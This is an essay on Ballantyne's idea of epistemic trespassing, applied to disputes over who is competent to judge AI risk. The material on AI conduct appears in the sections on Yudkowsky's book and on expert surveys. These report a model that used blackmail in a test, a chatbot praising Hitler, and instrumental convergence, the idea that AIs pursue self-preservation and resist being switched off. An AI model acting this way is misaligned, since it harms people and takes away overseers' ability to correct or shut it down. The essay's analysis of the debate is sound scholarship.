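# Epistemic trespassing charges in debates about AI risk

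## What epistemic trespassing is and why it is thought to be wrong

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another field where they lack competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the practice in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), and his leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling. Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat diseases such as cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such benefits and dismissed him as a crackpot. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

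Critics often accuse people who argue about AI risk of speaking outside their field. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes extinction or another large-scale catastrophe, including severe economic disruption. Critics have made this complaint about philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers. They have also made it about the rationalists, a community around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that took up AI risk early, and about superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, usually without special training in them. Few of these critics use Ballantyne's term, but they make the same kind of complaint, and his argument can be used to check whether it is justified.

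### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. The set can be very narrow, so a field need not match any academic discipline. An expert in a field has both enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to weigh that evidence well. Job titles and degrees don't make someone an expert. By this definition, a professor of computer science who works on databases is not an expert on how neural networks behave in situations unlike their training. An expert also need not be right. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. An expert may also properly answer that nobody knows yet.

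The edges of fields are often blurry. Biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same questions with different tools, and who gets to draw the line is itself in dispute, as Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*

Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridized questions, whose answers need evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each hold part of the answer to what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated free will as a matter for conceptual analysis and thought experiments. Then neuroscientists began to report unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and psychologists began to study what sways people's intuitions about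 the thought experiments. A philosopher who kept working as before now had only part of the relevant evidence. A question can also be hybridized while only one field is working on it.

"Will advanced AI cause a catastrophe?" is a hybridized question that draws on several fields. How capable AI systems will become, and how soon, is a question for machine learning, chip engineering and the economics of investment. Whether such systems would pursue aims their makers did not intend is partly an experimental question and partly one for decision theory and the philosophy of mind, since people disagree about what it takes for a machine to have aims. The damage a system could do depends on facts about computer security and biology. Political scientists and lawyers know more than engineers do about whether governments and firms would notice trouble and stop it. Combining all these judgments into a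 single probability is forecasting, which takes skills of its own. Nobody is an expert in all of these fields. If Ballantyne's definitions are right, almost everyone with a confident answer is trespassing in at least one of them, including people who are confident that there is nothing to worry about.

### Why noticing a trespass is a reason for doubt

Suppose an expert in one field accepts an answer to a question that also belongs to another field. She may have the skills to weigh the other field's evidence but not the evidence itself, she may have read the evidence but lack the skills to weigh it, or she may lack both. Ballantyne asks what she should think once she realizes she is in one of these positions.

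He argues that she knows the other field contains evidence or skills that bear on p, and knows that she falls short of the threshold for expertise there. So she has reached her answer without some of the relevant evidence or skills, which is not a reliable or responsible way to answer a question that needs both fields. She therefore seems to have broken a norm of good judgment, and she has a reason to be less confident. Philosophers call this kind of reason higher-order evidence, meaning that it concerns how she arrived at her belief and does not bear directly on whether p is true. For example, someone who learns that she had a fever when she added up a column of figures has a reason to distrust her total, even though she has learned nothing new about the figures.

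People often ignore relevant evidence, and are often right to, so this requirement may seem too demanding. Ballantyne considers a mechanic with two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic has good reason to think it is enough and can sensibly stop without knowing what the long one would have shown. Ballantyne accepts this but denies that the trespasser is in the same position, because someone who knows that a question is hybridized has good reason to think that one field's resources are not enough to answer it. The argument depends heavily on this step, and in any real dispute the accused can reply that the question was never hybridized in the relevant way and that their own field's resources settle it.

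Ballantyne's principle is that experts in one field who accept a claim, but recognize that they lack another field's evidence about it or the skills to weigh that evidence, have reason to lower their confidence in the claim unless they have reason to accept a defence. A defence is a reason to think that this particular act of trespassing breaks no norm of good judgment. Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall, which is a large gap when people disagree over whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 50%.

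The principle is about confident opinions. Ballantyne thinks it can be entirely proper to *investigate* questions beyond one's competence, and often better than adopting a view on them. A physicist who spends a year reading about neural networks and questioning the people who build them is investigating. If she then announces on television that the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent, or zero, the principle applies to her. Listeners may believe her, and experts may have to spend time correcting her.

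### Three defences

One defence of trespassing is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is sometimes true. Ballantyne concedes that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses astrology because he does not think those resources reliably establish anything. The defence also works if the other field's evidence could only support the trespasser's view. But in live debates across disciplines, the evidence usually points in several directions. It is also hard to recognize a worthless field from outside, and a trespasser who studied the field closely enough to expose it would no longer be trespassing. Academics are quick to dismiss work they do not do themselves. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, that one of its central puzzles, the Gettier problem, was a waste of time.

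Another defence is that one's own evidence is conclusive, whatever the other field may hold. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, the debate continues. Someone with conclusive evidence needs to explain why so many informed people remain unconvinced.

He expects the most common defence to be that skills learned in one field transfer to the other. The biologist Richard Dawkins has written that he does not see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. But an expert needs evidence as well as skills, so a trespasser whose skills did transfer would still have to acquire the other field's evidence. Whether the skills transfer at all is an empirical question that psychologists have studied for more than a century.

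### What the transfer studies found

In experiments published in 1901, practice at one task improved performance at others only to a limited extent. The results cast doubt on the belief, held by many educators at the time, that studying Latin or mathematics strengthened the mind in general. Later researchers tried to find out when practice at one task does help with others.

Ballantyne's example of success is an experiment that Charles Judd first ran in 1908 and that Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated in 1941. In the 1941 version, boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at a small target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it appeared to be, and a boy who aimed where he saw it would almost certainly miss. The experimenters randomly split the boys into two groups. They explained refraction to one group before it started shooting,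 and told the other only to try to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it.

So people can apply a general principle to a new case, though this case was similar to the old one. The boys had the same gun, place and purpose, and little time had passed. Psychologists call this near transfer. Far transfer is a move to a different subject, setting or purpose, and researchers are often pessimistic about it. Children in Brazil who worked out prices correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed at one about warfare with the same structure. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers asked middle school students how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep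 and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number.

A study comparing historians with school students comes closer to the situation of an expert in a neighbouring field. For *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high school seniors to think aloud while they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, the opening fight of the American Revolution, and to rank the documents by trustworthiness. Four of the historians specialised in American history. The other four included a medievalist and a specialist in Japan, both of whom knew little more about the Revolution than they remembered from high school. The students were strong: Wineburg wrote in an account for the American Historical Association that he chose only those who scored at least 50 percent on history questions that at least two thirds of a national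 sample had got wrong.

The documents included a passage from a school textbook that contradicted the eyewitness accounts from both sides. The historians ranked it last, below an extract from a novel. One student, with perfect grades and detailed knowledge of the period, ranked it first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts". The medievalist could answer only a third of the basic factual questions about the Revolution, yet he read the documents much as the American specialists did. He noticed that the writer of a letter from the colonists to London was professing loyalty to the king while blaming the king's government.

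Ballantyne concludes from the study that skill declines with distance from one's specialty, since the specialists in American history did better than the other historians, who did better than the students. That is a fair reading, but the medievalist also gives trespassers some support, because his way of reading carried over into a period he hardly knew. The student, by contrast, knew plenty of the field's facts but lacked its skills. The study had eight historians and eight students, too few to show how common either case is. Wineburg also gave the medievalist the right documents, which an outsider normally has to find alone.

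Ballantyne draws two lessons for the transfer defence. The first is that people ordinarily learn whether they are good at something by checking their record, and a trespasser has no record in the new field. A classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, for example, should demonstrate it by playing. The second is that applying general rules of good thinking, such as considering both sides, requires background knowledge, because a person who does not know a field cannot easily say what the other side is. Experts who know beforehand that two fields share a deep structure are better placed to transfer their skills, and some forecasters and mathematicians would say this describes them.

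### Whether trespassers can tell

Ballantyne uses the Dunning-Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999, to explain why trespassers seldom look worried even though trespassing is common and hard to defend. People who know little about a subject tend to overestimate how much they know. The suggested reason is that recognizing a right answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Ballantyne therefore predicts that many trespassers will be unaware of their poor judgment. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2018) describes coordinated projects in which Dunning's group studies what makes people trespass and Ballantyne studies when they should not.

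Ballantyne calls the Dunning-Kruger effect well confirmed, but psychologists today would be more guarded. Low scorers do overrate themselves on average, but psychologists disagree about why. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom group always includes people who scored below their usual level. They will look overconfident even if they know themselves as well as anyone else does, because their opinion of themselves did not drop with their score. This, together with the common tendency to rate oneself above average, produces most of the pattern even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. Some analyses that allow for this still find that weak performers are worse at judging their own answers, while others find very little difference. The original experiments also tested students on subjects like logic and grammar, so it is a guess that a Nobel laureate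 in an unfamiliar field would show the same blindness. Pauling's case makes that guess tempting, but Ballantyne's principle does not depend on it.

### What a trespasser can do instead

The most demanding remedy is to become an expert in both fields. When scientists began to claim that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of their science to judge what it showed. Ballantyne admits that few people in either field have done the same.

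An easier way to avoid trespassing is to address a narrower question. A metaphysician can ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, rather than whether humans are free. Even that may not be narrow enough, because experiments on people's intuitions and work on the laws of nature now bear on it. An expert can also make a conditional claim, that q follows if the other field shows that p. A philosopher might say that *if* training produces machines with lasting aims, those machines would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and let people who study training determine whether it does produce them. Ballantyne counts such a claim as part of the speaker's own field. A disclaimer offers weaker protection. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), a study of courtroom experts, argues that witnesses who merely add that they are not speaking as experts have still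 trespassed.

Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, so he puts most hope in collaboration across fields. He thinks it can give outsiders an "easement", the legal term for a right to cross someone else's land. If a colleague from the other field has tested an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has more reason to believe it. He acknowledges, but does not solve, the problem that an outsider may not know whether the colleague represents the field, or what to do when equally qualified colleagues disagree. Such colleagues disagree sharply about AI risk.

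### Three replies

Ballantyne's principle applies only when experts recognize their own limitations, and as far as anyone can tell, Pauling never did. DiPaolo (2022) argues that an account of what is wrong with trespassing should cover the cases that prompted the question, and should hold whether or not trespassers admit what they are doing. He adds that the explanation should involve their being experts. Ballantyne's has trouble here, because a layperson who knows that she lacks evidence has just as much reason to lower her confidence. Yet few people are alarmed when an uncle who is an engineer gives his opinions on politics at dinner. The difference seems to be that strangers took Pauling's word about vitamins because of his prizes. If so, trespassing is wrong partly because of the trust that trespassers attract, and this would still be true if they privately had doubts.

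A clinical ethicist has raised a different objection, that crossing into another field is not suspicious in itself. For example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant because the patient cannot absorb enough food to survive the procedure. She has judged well without claiming that oncology is irrelevant, that her own evidence is conclusive, or that she has an oncologist's skills. Fields overlap or contain one another, so competence in one brings some competence in neighboring fields. A hospital lawyer who helps draft the policy on brain death can speak with authority about its definition, but not about ventilator settings. The argument is persuasive for hospitals, where people from different fields have worked together for years. It gives less support to someone from a distant field, and the ethicist accepts that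 suspicion should grow as the connection between fields weakens.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, grant that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but deny that this is enough. A justified trespasser also needs a sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking the opinions and the shape of a debate very seriously and dissenting carefully. This know-how comes from long experience in a field, and outsiders almost never have it. A newcomer might, for example, have read every paper without knowing which results insiders quietly discount. AI risk is a hard case for this view because the subject is young and it is not obvious who has the long experience.

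Levy's *No Trespassing!* extends the worry to laypeople who try to decide between experts, which he considers much like trespassing. His example also shows how narrow competence can be, since someone who understands how viruses evolve will typically not be competent to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm.

An accusation of trespassing is therefore easier to make than to support. Four questions help test it. What is the speaker's home field, defined by the questions they can answer rather than by their job title? Which field have they entered? What evidence or skill from that field do they lack, and would it affect their conclusion? What defence, if any, do they offer?

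## The charge against philosophers and rationalists

At a conference in Stockholm in June 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, answered a question about AI warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Hawking, a physicist, had said that AI could end mankind, and Musk had said that it could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Schmidt called both men brilliant but pointed out that neither was a computer scientist, according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk*.

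The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same complaint in 2017. He told an audience at MIT that people who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves" (Axios, *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*). He added that people who do work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. In spring 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". AGI refers to machines that match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A blogger who writes as jai (2023) quoted LeCun's remark to dispute it in *Most Leading AI Experts Believe That Advanced AI Could Be Extremely Dangerous to Humanity*.

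None of the three men used the term epistemic trespassing in these remarks, but their complaint has the same form. They assumed that the danger of AI is a question for the people who build it. But Schmidt's own reason for calm was that if computers became so clever that they wanted to destroy us, humans would notice and start turning them off. Whether people would notice in time, and whether a company would switch off a system that was making it money, are questions about organizations. A computer scientist has no special training in them, so by the standard he applied to Hawking, Schmidt was trespassing too. Brooks has a better case. Builders do know things about the distance between a demonstration and a working product that a philosopher may not. That knowledge helps in estimating how soon a dangerous system could exist, but much less in predicting what the system would do.

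### The 2016 argument over Bostrom

AI researchers criticized Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, more than any other outsider in those years. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much smarter than humans could have disastrous effects and that people should start work on the problem long before anyone could build one. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *MIT Technology Review* with a survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. In March of that year the main American association for AI research had sent one question to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than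 25 years and 25% chose never.

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that about 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of their comments, including one from an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI (BioEdge, *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*).

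The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that autumn with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had never asked the fellows whether AI was a threat. He had asked them about timing and then inferred that anyone who expected a long wait was not worried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom thought the typical dates in his own surveys were too early and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change risks more than 25 years away.

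Bostrom did ask about the threat in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Etzioni apologized for printing the Trump comparison but maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that he had supplied some with his survey.

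Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, but both sides treated the opinions of AI researchers as the evidence that mattered. Neither survey shows that someone who has spent a career on planning algorithms or computer vision can predict how a superintelligent machine would affect the world. The surveys measured what AI researchers believed, which does not settle whether they were experts on the question in Ballantyne's sense.

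### Credentials, evidence and record

Critics conflate three complaints about Bostrom and the rationalists: that they lack credentials, that they lack evidence, and that their past forecasts were poor. Answering each complaint would require a different kind of fact.

The complaint about credentials is the weakest, since a degree is only a rough sign of competence. It comes up most often about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree and has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. When he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, some reviewers dwelt on his background. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* brings up his Harry Potter fan fiction with a "yes, really" and links it to a collapsed cryptocurrency business and an alleged murder cult. Those details affect how a reader feels about Yudkowsky but have no bearing on machine learning. Other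 reviewers criticized the writing. The New Statesman's reviewer (2025) thought the book as much science fiction as polemic, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only thing that matters about a claim like the book's is whether it is correct.

The complaint about evidence is more serious. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their critics tell them that this work will destroy the world. They take the book's central claim to be that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, which will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. They found almost no experimental support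 in the chapter that makes this case. The chapter includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

An online appendix to the book lists real incidents, such as a model that used blackmail in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviors, so these cases count against the idea that AIs have alien drives. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore expect a closer match between what developers train for and what they get.

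Their main objection is that the theory makes no predictions anyone can check in time. They argue that if friendly behaviour today is no evidence of a system's real motives, then a colleague who brings cookies to the office could equally be suspected of planning to poison everyone. A commenter on the essay answered that arguments about machines that do not exist yet have to be partly logical, and that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Another pointed out that the motives need not be alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too.

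The objection counts against near-certainty, because a theory that fits every observation has never been tested. But Barnett and colleagues are forecasting too. They expect a long middle period in which AIs are strong enough to cause trouble but weak enough to correct, and they support this partly with comparisons to cars, planes and Microsoft. Only some of their criticism is a charge of trespassing. If Yudkowsky and Soares misunderstand how training works, they lack knowledge that machine learning researchers have. But if the problem is that nobody has evidence about superintelligent machines, an equally confident insider would be just as much at fault.

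### Yudkowsky's forecasts

The best-known version of the complaint about forecasts came from Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance and shares much of Yudkowsky's concern. He wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high. He thought some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky for lacking credentials, but argued that newcomers should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

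Garfinkel collected some of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with modest computing power finding a deep insight and writing a program that could rewrite itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central to progress in AI. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and acknowledged that Hanson had praised a project that came to nothing and that Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's on some other points.

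One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had explained his reasons at length, so critics should refute his arguments and leave his credibility alone. This is good advice for people with the time and background to follow it, but most people have neither. Garfinkel replied with the example of someone who has only ten hours to form a view about an application of nanotechnology. That person could not learn the chemistry and would do better to find out what informed people think, which requires deciding whom to trust.

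An AI safety researcher made a subtler objection in the same discussion, arguing that people who break new ground always have mixed records, while those who make no bold claims have nothing to be wrong about. On this view, one should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but take very seriously his judgment about which ideas matter. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Those probabilities can matter a great deal in practice. Another commenter calculated that for someone who gives AI a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by engineered pandemics loses nearly all its value, because it would help in only one future out of 10,000, whereas for someone who puts the chance below 50%, it keeps more than half.

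Garfinkel later conceded that he had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his early insight. A few examples picked by a critic also can't establish how often someone is wrong. Still, of the three complaints, this one comes closest to Ballantyne's test for people who say their skills carry over to a new field, which is to look at their track record. It tests Yudkowsky's confidence but doesn't apply to Bostrom or Russell, and even about Yudkowsky it settles little by itself. In The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the reviewer brought up the nanotechnology forecast again and added that a serial doom-monger can "still be right".

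### Insiders who are worried too

People usually answer LeCun by naming AI researchers who disagree with him. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander (2015) had already compiled such a list, restricted to professors and industry scientists of high standing. By 2023 the names were more famous and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio had just endorsed a pause in research on more advanced systems. Jai added statements of concern from OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind, and concluded that LeCun was misrepresenting his field.

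Citing Hinton and Bengio answers LeCun's claim about who is worried, but it does not make a philosopher competent. The nearest thing in Ballantyne is the easement that a colleague's check can give, but Hinton and Bengio may have reached the same conclusion as Bostrom or Yudkowsky for their own reasons, without checking either man's argument. An outsider can also choose which insider to cite. LeCun, who holds the same prize as Hinton and Bengio, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, and Taylor (2023) quoted him in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

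The worried insiders also made fairly modest claims. Bengio argued that we need a pause because we understand very little about what could go wrong. Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. Such statements are good evidence that the question is open, and they support 99% confidence in disaster no more than they support certainty of safety.

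### Whether there is a field to trespass on

Another reply is that the question belongs to no existing field of experts. Karnofsky (2021) argued this in *AI Timelines* about forecasts of transformative AI, by which he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He listed the questions that his organization, the funder Open Philanthropy, had studied to make such forecasts, including how AI models compare with brains, what it costs to train a large system, and whether economic growth could become explosive. These questions draw on AI, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory, and no single job or degree covers them all.

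Karnofsky particularly opposed leaving the forecasts to AI researchers. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to predict climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting is a different activity from building. He also thought it unwise to wait for a proper field to form, because that might take decades and because no one will scrutinize a hypothesis enough to refute it if everyone ignores it until experts agree on it.

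This resembles an extreme version of Ballantyne's defence that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, because it claims there is no other field. But a hybridized question requires the resources of several existing fields, whether or not it has its own, and an outsider could trespass in any of the areas Karnofsky lists.

His organization acted as though it accepted this. It sent its report on brains and AI training to machine learning researchers, and its report on economic growth to economists. The critique *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. This is close to the collaboration Ballantyne recommends, and a better defence than the claim that no field exists. However, it covers only forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, not whether the result would be a catastrophe.

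### Epistemic squatting

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, turned the accusation against experts in 2021. He wrote in Noahpinion that experts are, in practice, people whom other members of their community call experts, and that a community can certify itself without knowing what it claims to know. He called this epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who promised for decades that their theory could be tested, and a school of macroeconomists who won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to the economy. Economists had been debunking those models for years, but the school lost its dominance only after critics took the case to the public.

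Smith also thinks Ballantyne neglects the good that outsiders do, and he describes three ways in which they help:

- They bring new ideas. In one study, researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get workers to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.
- They make incumbents work harder, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting.
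- They are freer to break a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official advice, and the health authorities later came round.

Smith grants that the pandemic also produced plenty of cranks.

LeCun's remark is open to Smith's objection. People who build AI models can prove that they know how to build them, much as chemists prove their skill by making useful chemicals, but this doesn't prove that they can foresee the models' effects on the world. Their authority on that question needs a separate argument. Eminent insiders have misjudged their own subjects before. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Szilard was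 also a physicist, so the story doesn't support trusting outsiders instead.

Smith's reply, like Karnofsky's, argues that the other field has nothing to offer, though here the field exists but lacks real authority. Showing that its members are squatters does not give authority to the person who exposed them. Most of the benefits Smith describes come from outsiders *proposing* ideas for other people to judge, as the roofers and skaters did, and Ballantyne does not object to that. Rationalists can be squatters too. They cite one another and are used to speaking with authority on AI risk, and Karnofsky, who takes the risk seriously, agreed in 2021 that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular.

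### The burden of proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) shifts attention from the people who warn to the people who dismiss the warnings. He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart cases, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution instead, because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal.

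Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

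Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the worries of scientists like Russell so confidently. This amounts to a charge of trespassing against the sceptics, though he doesn't call it that. He even recommends distrusting dismissive people who *are* experts, unless they have seriously estimated the chance that they are wrong.

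The argument has something in common with Ballantyne's defence from conclusive evidence. An outsider normally has to worry about what evidence experts in the other field have. But if only near-certainty of safety would justify ignoring the risk, and nobody in that field is nearly certain, then the outsider needs very little competence, and no mastery of that evidence, to make a strong case that the risk deserves attention.

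Price's rule also supports very little beyond giving warnings attention. Someone could invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster and use the rule to demand almost anything, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that people's estimates for AI are far from tiny, and that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. That brings back the issue of who is competent to make the estimates. The probability required should also depend on what the proposed response would sacrifice. Research on AI safety costs little compared with the possible loss, so a small probability is enough to justify it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more advanced AI, which would mean giving up or delaying whatever good it could do. Justifying a halt requires evidence about how likely the disaster is and whether a halt would prevent it, which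 Price's rule doesn't provide.

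## The charge against machine learning researchers and economists

Price criticised journal editors, but other writers say much the same about the people who build AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed "wrong experts" among the causes of scepticism. He argued that most AI researchers do not work on safety, and that expertise in developing AI is not expertise in making it safe.

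Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make the charge in Ballantyne's terms in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments. They object to the claim, in a 2018 publication by Peter Bentley and others, that the opinions that matter are those of the people who build and test AI products. They reply that these engineers are using one field's resources to answer a hybridized question, and that they assume their skills transfer and become overconfident. The mistake is easy to make because AI research and AI safety seem closely related. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI researcher who makes a claim about safety should let safety experts assess it, and become more or less confident depending on what they say.

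This remedy fits badly with the rest of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's chapter. They defend safety researchers who do not write code by arguing that a person can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. They also dismiss the idea that only a select few are qualified to judge AI risk, calling it authority bias. Bentley could answer that safety experts have now become the select few. To avoid a double standard, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy would have to show that safety researchers judge AI risk better than the people who build AI, not just that they have thought about it longer.

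### What AI researchers know about safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure the gap in knowledge. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 who answered rated how well they knew four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

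One of the concepts was instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The results for all eight concepts were:

| Concept | Little or no familiarity |
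|---|---|
| Alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a standard statistical method) | 2% |
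| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training examples) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a family of statistical models) | 41% |

The respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

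That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Only about one in ten people replied, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. If so, AI researchers in general know even less about safety than the survey suggests, but fewer than the reported 77% may agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Very few respondents were safety researchers, apparently only seven, since their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

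The choice of vocabulary matters more, because all four safety terms come from the literature of people who take the risk seriously, including coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky introduced. A sceptic could write a similar test using terms from robotics or the economics of automation, and safety researchers might do badly on it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most hardly knew the term. Anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way is doing empirical risk minimization, yet 43% of these experts had little or no familiarity with the phrase.

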